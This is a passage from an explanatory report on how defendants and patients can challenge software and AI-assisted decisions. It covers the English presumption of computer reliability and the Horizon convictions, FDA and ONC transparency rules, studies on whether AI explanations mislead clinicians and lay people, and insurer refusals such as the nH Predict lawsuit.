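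Even if the federal courts adopted the rule, it would not help someone in Loomis's position, because the Federal Rules of Evidence largely do not apply to bail and sentencing. It also would not cover a face match that police used only to find a suspect, since nobody would present the match as evidence.

### England and Wales: the computer is presumed to work

Courts in England and Wales, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Once somebody produces such evidence, the party relying on the computer has to prove that it worked, according to EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a summary for expert witnesses.

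Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use a document it had produced. This became a burden as computers spread. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the section served "no useful purpose", according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*. Parliament then repealed the section, and the presumption of reliability took its place.

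In the same period, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office prosecuted many of the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting on the basis of Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). There were 90 convictions in the 11 years before that, so the average rose from about eight a year to more than 50, which should have made someone suspect the new software.

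Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was one of those convicted. In 2010, a jury found her guilty of stealing more than £74,000, and she went to prison while pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for data about faults in Horizon. Because of the presumption, she needed evidence of a fault to challenge the computer, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had that evidence. English prosecutors, much like American ones, have a duty to disclose material that could help the defence, but Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains that the Post Office withheld what it knew about the system's problems from the people it prosecuted.

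A civil case led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates established in 2019 that Horizon was unreliable. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more through an Act in May 2024. Horizon was ordinary accounting software that made no predictions. People wrote its code, and an expert with access could have examined it years earlier. The sub-postmasters needed records of known errors and of changes to their accounts, records of a kind that even the most complex AI system can keep.

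### Attempts to reform the presumption

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, and to exclude data that a device merely records. That distinction could be hard to apply to a case like Horizon. The Post Office might have said that Horizon only recorded what a branch sold, although the shortfalls came from the system's calculations.

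Probable Futures, a research project on AI in policing, argued in its response that prosecutors and developers should have to prove that a system is reliable. It also wanted prosecutors to treat the known errors of probabilistic tools as evidence that could help the defence. Ministers from successive governments have resisted changing the presumption because almost every criminal case involves some computer evidence, as Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone and cash register worked, trials would take longer. A rule limited to disputed or complex software would be less of a burden, but someone would have to define which software it covers.

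In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would bring back section 69. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, supported the amendment. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew it after the minister suggested there might be another way forward. In March, peers discussed a plan to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. One speaker complained that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how a person could prove a glitch without "proper access to the system", according to the March transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

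The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee has taken up evidence from computers. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the item as rules to encourage compliance with existing conditions of admissibility, which suggests a modest change. Such rules might make prosecutors say more about a program before trial. They would not help a defendant who asked for the error log and didn't get it, unless the judge also ordered its disclosure.

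The dispute continues over Capture, the program some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the first Capture case was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it. The woman convicted in that case has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the outcome.

### What a defence team should request

A request for "the algorithm" invites a refusal, because it is broad and gives the judge no reason to think that the answer would matter. The courts in *Pickett* and *Wakefield* both wanted to know why the defence needed the code. A lawyer will usually do better by choosing a ground of challenge and asking for the records that bear on it:

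| Ground of challenge | For a bail or sentencing score | For software evidence of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is wrong | The completed form and the source of each answer | The original sample data or unedited footage |
| An unlawful or irrelevant factor | The inputs and their weights, or reruns with one fact changed | The analyst's settings and edits, and reruns with different ones |
| A software fault | The approved specification, the version that ran, and its code and logs | The same, with bug reports and all changes since validation |
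| Unreliable for people like her | Error rates for local defendants like her, with the version tested | Error rates for similar samples or faces, and permission to test the program |
| No proper human decision | The judge's own reasons and a record of what she read | The name of the analyst who ran and checked the program, to question at trial |

The demand in the first row is the easiest to win, since even the court that ruled against Loomis accepted that he could check and correct his answers. In American cases, the lawyer should also ask the prosecutor in writing for any known errors in the program and cite *Brady*. If the vendor claims a trade secret, she can offer a protective order in the same letter, so that the judge has a workable alternative to refusing.

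A defendant should first ask that the prosecutor, the laboratory and the vendor preserve the version of the program that ran, with its weights, settings and logs. Arguments about access can take years, and in that time the vendor may update the program many times, or the program may update itself. An order to disclose the version that ran will be of little use if nobody kept a copy.

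## What patients can demand

The information a patient needs depends on what the software helped someone decide. If a doctor used it to recommend an operation, she needs enough information to choose whether to have it, and she can refuse without giving a reason. If an insurer used it to refuse payment for her care, she needs information she can use to persuade somebody on appeal that the refusal was wrong, often while paying for the care herself or going without it.

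### Consent to treatment

A doctor needs a patient's *informed consent* before treating them. To obtain it, the doctor must explain the treatment's significant risks, its likely benefits and the reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing. Some American states require doctors to disclose what a competent doctor normally would, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. The UK Supreme Court adopted a standard based on the patient's point of view in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* in 2015.

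Suppose software marks a spot on a patient's lung scan as probable cancer, and her doctor recommends surgery. The doctor must tell her about the risks of surgery and the option of waiting for another scan. It is less clear whether the doctor must mention the software. The law professor Glenn Cohen concluded in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that existing American law mostly does not require it. Doctors also draw on textbooks and colleagues' opinions, and nobody expects them to list these. A patient who sued over the omission would usually have to show that the information would have changed the decision and that the treatment harmed her.

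Ethicists disagree about whether doctors should tell patients when they use AI. Hatherley, who described the problem of update opacity, argues against a general duty to do so in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* He worries that hospitals could use disclosure to avoid responsibility, since a patient who agreed to the use of AI might seem to have accepted its mistakes. Ploug and Holm defend a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning, partly because of bias and opacity, but patients can't use that right if nobody tells them about the software.

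Much of this disagreement is about whether the use of AI matters to the patient's choice. The hospital's use of software may not matter much in itself, and a description of the network's layers would not help the patient choose. But if the software often mistakes old scars for tumours, and the patient has scarred lungs, the recommendation to operate is less certain than it sounds. Under the ordinary rules of consent, a reasonable patient would want to know about this risk of unnecessary surgery.

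Texas and California now require some disclosure of AI use in health care. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI produces. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that a clinic writes with generative AI. Each message must include a notice that AI produced it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it first. Neither law requires anyone to explain how the software reached its output.

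Quebec's Law 5 gives patients a right to an explanation of automated decisions in health care and a right to contest fully automated ones, according to Zawati's *The Right to Explanation in AI* (2025). Legislators said during the debates that an explanation should cover what the decision was and how the system made it, but these statements do not bind the courts. Zawati expects the right either to achieve nothing or to burden doctors with explaining systems that nobody can explain.

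A doctor who cannot explain a neural network can still tell the patient which scan the network analysed, what it concluded, how often it is wrong about people like her, and whether the doctor agrees. The more serious limit on what patients can demand is that a right to contest fully automated decisions would seldom apply, because doctors usually make the final decision.

### What American device law requires for doctors

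American law pays more attention to what the software's maker tells the doctor. Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a treatment guideline.
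3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition comes close to a right to an explanation, but it gives nobody that right. A maker that does not meet it has broken no rule. Its product remains a device, and the FDA can clear an opaque device based on tests. Some software is a device however well its maker explains it. This includes the lung-scan software, because it analyses an image, and software that gives medical recommendations directly to patients, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements against some low-risk products.

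The current guidance on these conditions is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. It replaced a version from 6 January that the agency had published without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of that size. The guidance is not binding. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends that makers who want to meet the fourth condition give doctors:

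- the software's purpose and the patients it is for
- the inputs it needs and how to obtain them
- a plain-language summary of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, including groups for which performance is untested or varies widely
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected inputs

This applies even if the software is complex or proprietary. A doctor therefore does not need to follow the whole calculation, and the summary of the method can describe a machine-learning technique. The last item could be particularly useful to a patient, because if the software warned her doctor that a kidney test was missing from her file, the doctor could order the test before changing her medicine.

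Doctors also need time to review a recommendation. The FDA does not consider software for critical, urgent decisions to meet the fourth condition, because people rely more on automated suggestions under time pressure. Under the guidance, the FDA does not intend to regulate as a device a tool that uses a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test to predict their general future risk of heart attacks and similar events. A version that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours remains a device under FDA oversight.

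### The end of the federal "model card"

A separate federal rule used the certification of electronic health records to give doctors information about predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and ONC (2024) revised its criteria for decision-support tools. Developers who supplied a predictive tool as part of a certified product had to provide "source attributes", known in the industry as a model card, which included the tool's intended use, training data, test results and update schedule. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that certified products supported care at more than 96% of hospitals.

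ONC has now abolished this requirement. A final rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective 28 December, removes both the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians did not engage with the information. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that the earlier proposal had also cited a lack of evidence of clinical usefulness.

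The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the criterion, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI themselves. It adds that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

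Low readership is a weak reason to abolish the model cards. Doctors may well have ignored them, since few have time to read about training data between appointments, but a hospital committee might consult them once before buying a tool, and an injured patient's lawyer might need them two years later. Hospitals that still want the information will have to negotiate for it, and Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises them to review their vendor contracts. A patient can ask what her hospital obtained, but this rule never gave her a right to see it.

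### Whether explanations protect anyone from a wrong answer

The fourth condition in device law assumes that a doctor who sees the basis for a recommendation is more likely to notice a bad one. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested a similar idea in a 2023 randomised study in *JAMA*. They showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were in each case.

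Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A model with ordinary accuracy raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when heatmaps accompanied its answers. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant areas, such as bone, which could have warned anyone who knew how to interpret them, but most clinicians did not make use of this warning.

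A newer study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), looked at the patients' side too. It asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, half showing dark skin, and answered both with and without help from an AI model. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse pictures.

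The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures from the published version. With the model's help, the average accuracy of the lay participants rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The preprint also breaks down the change, in percentage points, by what people saw:

| What the person saw | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
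|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The last column depends heavily on how often the model is right. If p is that share, the overall effect of the written explanation is

13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

With p at 10/12, this gives about 7.7 points. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, the effect would fall to zero at about 61% accuracy. The written explanation therefore seems to have helped mainly by making people follow a good model more often. They also followed it more often when it was wrong, and those are the cases where a patient contesting a diagnosis needs help. This extra harm, compared with giving the bare answer, was only just statistically significant.

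Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, which was to name the disease in each photograph from a wide range of skin conditions. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The model's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. Doctors gained most from seeing the model's answer alone (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7), though this difference was not statistically significant. When the model was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that doctors check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while other people use it to form an opinion.

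That is plausible, and 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the model more than the doctors did. But the doctors also had little accuracy to lose, since someone who would have misdiagnosed a photograph anyway can't do worse by following a wrong suggestion. Jabbour's clinicians started at 73% accuracy, and the biased models did mislead them. Timing also affected the doctors' results. Those who saw the model's answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis were 19 percentage points more likely to be right only when the model was right. With about 19 doctors in each group, that is a difference of about four people, so the study needs repeating.

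Both experiments used models that are now old, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but it might also give more persuasive explanations for the ones it still makes.

### What a patient can use

If an explanation of the model's reasoning can mislead patients, hospitals need something else to offer them. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, begins with a scan on which an AI system gives a nodule an 87% probability of cancer. The radiologist has the number and a heatmap, and neither tells her how to answer when the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer. Ankolekar proposes that an explanation for patients could cover four things:

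- what the system recommends, and for which decision
- how confident it is, and what that means in practice
- its important limitations, such as known gaps in performance for particular groups
- the other options

Each of these could affect what the patient does next, and none requires anyone to trace the calculation. Suppose the system recommends an immediate biopsy. If the 87% is accurate, about 87 of every 100 nodules with that score turn out to be cancer, and most patients would probably agree to the biopsy. If the developer tested the system on few people with scarred lungs, a patient with that condition might ask for a second radiologist's opinion first.

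A model's stated confidence is useful only if somebody has checked it. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) asked three AI models to rate their confidence in their diagnoses from one to five. On 318 cases, their average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.2, and the ratings varied little between cases that dermatologists found easy and hard. A patient who heard "four out of five" from such a model would learn almost nothing about her case. The hospital should instead tell her how often the system was right in past cases like hers.

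Ankolekar would judge an explanation by whether patients can answer these questions after the appointment, which is a demanding test. Lutton (2026), in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*, reports a trial in which people identified skin conditions from photographs. They were right 22.8% of the time with an AI tool, compared with 7.9% for those without it, but the tool did not improve their understanding of what to do next. Ankolekar also points out that between 22% and 58% of people in the EU report difficulty using health information. A patient who asks "What would you do if the computer had found nothing?" may learn more than one who asks how the computer works, because the answer shows whether the doctor has other reasons for the recommendation.

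### When an insurer refuses to pay

Refusing consent doesn't help a patient who wants treatment her insurer won't fund. American law gives her a right to the reasons for the denial and to a review of it, but the details depend on her type of insurance.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers most private employers' health plans. A plan that refuses coverage must give the patient its specific reasons in language she can understand, identify the plan terms it applied, and describe any missing information that could change the result. If the plan relied on an internal rule, guideline or protocol, it must include this in the refusal letter or offer her a free copy. She could argue that a scoring formula or threshold in the insurer's software is such a rule. Someone who is neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate must then review the case afresh.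 If the plan still refuses on medical grounds, she can usually take the case to an independent reviewer.

Gene Lokken, whose insurer stopped paying for his rehabilitation, had a Medicare Advantage plan. Private insurers run these plans for people eligible for Medicare, the government's insurance for older and some disabled people. Before a plan stops paying for a nursing facility stay, it normally has to give the patient at least two days' notice. The patient can ask an independent organisation for a fast review, generally by noon on the day before payment ends. The plan then has to send her a detailed explanation. An ill patient or her family may therefore have about a day to decide whether to appeal, without having seen the detailed reasons.

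Medicare's rules allow these plans to use algorithms, with limits. Since 2024, the plans have had to follow Medicare's own coverage criteria and consider each patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, explained in February 2024 that a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care but cannot end her care based on that prediction alone. The plan must first assess her actual condition, and a physician or another suitable professional must review any refusal on medical grounds. CMS later proposed further rules on AI in these plans but left them out of its final rule in April 2025.

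California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, sets similar limits for insurers that the state regulates. Software that helps an insurer decide whether care is necessary must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups of people, and state regulators can inspect it. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse, delay or change care on medical grounds. Insurers must describe their use of such software in their written policies, but they do not have to mention it in individual refusal letters. The law also leaves out many Californians, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans and employers' self-funded plans.

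### The nH Predict case and Medicare's own trial

The lawsuit by Lokken's estate and other families shows how hard these limits are to enforce. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but he allowed the claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the families can argue that nH Predict made them instead. The order to produce documents followed in March 2026, and the court has not ruled on whether the allegations are true.

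To win on this argument, the families need evidence of what people did with nH Predict's predictions, but they do not need to prove that the tool was inaccurate. In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had set employees a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the algorithm predicted. If that is correct, even an employee who read every patient's file would have had a strong incentive to match the prediction. UnitedHealth told reporters that the tool is a guide and does not determine coverage.

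CMS is also testing AI in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required approval before treatment. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is scheduled to end in December 2031. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, including certain skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and knee operations. A licensed clinician has to make any decision not to approve a request.

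The companies receive a share of the money their reviews save Medicare, which gives them a reason to refuse doubtful cases. CMS adjusts the payments for quality and lets doctors resubmit a request as often as they like. But a patient cannot formally appeal a company's refusal to approve a treatment in advance. Her doctor can send more evidence, or go ahead with the treatment and submit the bill. If Medicare then refuses to pay, that refusal can be appealed, but a patient who is unwilling to risk the cost may never get that far.

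### What appeal figures show

The families suing UnitedHealth alleged that nH Predict had an error rate of over 90%, based on the share of appeals against refusals that patients won. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, about two of every 1,000 people refused would appeal, and the other 998 cases would provide no evidence of whether the refusals were correct.

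Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole have the same problem. According to the health research organisation KFF, the plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, so plans reversed about 9.6% of all refusals. If every refusal had been appealed, the share reversed could have been anywhere from about 9.6%, if all the additional appeals failed, to about 98%, if they all succeeded. The appeal figures cannot narrow this range, because the people who appeal differ from those who don't. For example, a doctor is more likely to appeal if the refusal looks plainly wrong.

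A random sample avoids this selection. For a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had doctors and coverage experts examine a sample of refusals by the largest Medicare Advantage insurers from one week in June 2019. About 13% of the refused requests for advance approval met Medicare's coverage rules. This figure is older than the 81.7% but a much better guide to the overall error rate. Neither figure isolates refusals that involved AI. A plan may also reverse a refusal simply because the doctor has sent a missing document.

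The high success rate is still encouraging for a patient whose doctor thinks the refusal is wrong and will supply evidence, because her case resembles the ones that people appeal. Appeals succeed less often in some other kinds of insurance. KFF found that people with plans from the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov, appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, and insurers upheld 56% of the appealed refusals.

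### A refusal letter that a patient could use

A typical unhelpful letter tells the patient that she "no longer meets the criteria for skilled care". She can't tell from this which criterion she failed or what in her record led the insurer to think so. Suppose instead that an 86-year-old woman recovering from a broken hip received this invented letter on 11 March:

> We will stop paying for your stay at the nursing facility on 14 March. Medicare covers such a stay while you need skilled nursing or therapy every day. Dr Lee, a rehabilitation physician, decided today that you no longer do. She relied on your therapist's note of 9 March, which records that you walked 50 metres with a frame and climbed four stairs without help. On 25 February, our software (version 4.2) predicted that you would be ready to leave on 13 March. Dr Lee saw this prediction. In our latest test of this version, the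 predicted date was at least five days too early for 30 of every 100 patients over 85 who lived alone. If the note is wrong, or you need daily treatment for another reason, you can ask your doctor or therapist to send us a record that shows this. You have until noon on 13 March to appeal by calling the independent reviewer on the number below. We will send you your file, the software's output and the log of Dr Lee's review for free.

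The patient's daughter could read the therapist's note that evening. She might find that it describes another patient, or that her mother has fallen since it was written. She could also point out that her mother lives alone, and that the software often predicts a date that is too early for people who do. The software's version number would let an expert check whether the insurer had quoted the right test.

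American insurers already have to give specific reasons and explain how to appeal. None of the rules described above clearly requires the letter's middle paragraph, which gives the software's version, its prediction and its error rate for similar patients. An insurer that tests its software by group would already have this information and could add it to the letter automatically, while an insurer that doesn't would have to admit that it doesn't know how often the software is wrong about patients like her.

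Even a letter this specific could be misleading, because Dr Lee might have accepted the predicted date first and then looked for a note to support it. The log would help to show whether she did, since it would record when she opened the file, what she read and for how long. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. If the log showed that Dr Lee's review was that short, the patient could argue that no physician had really assessed her.
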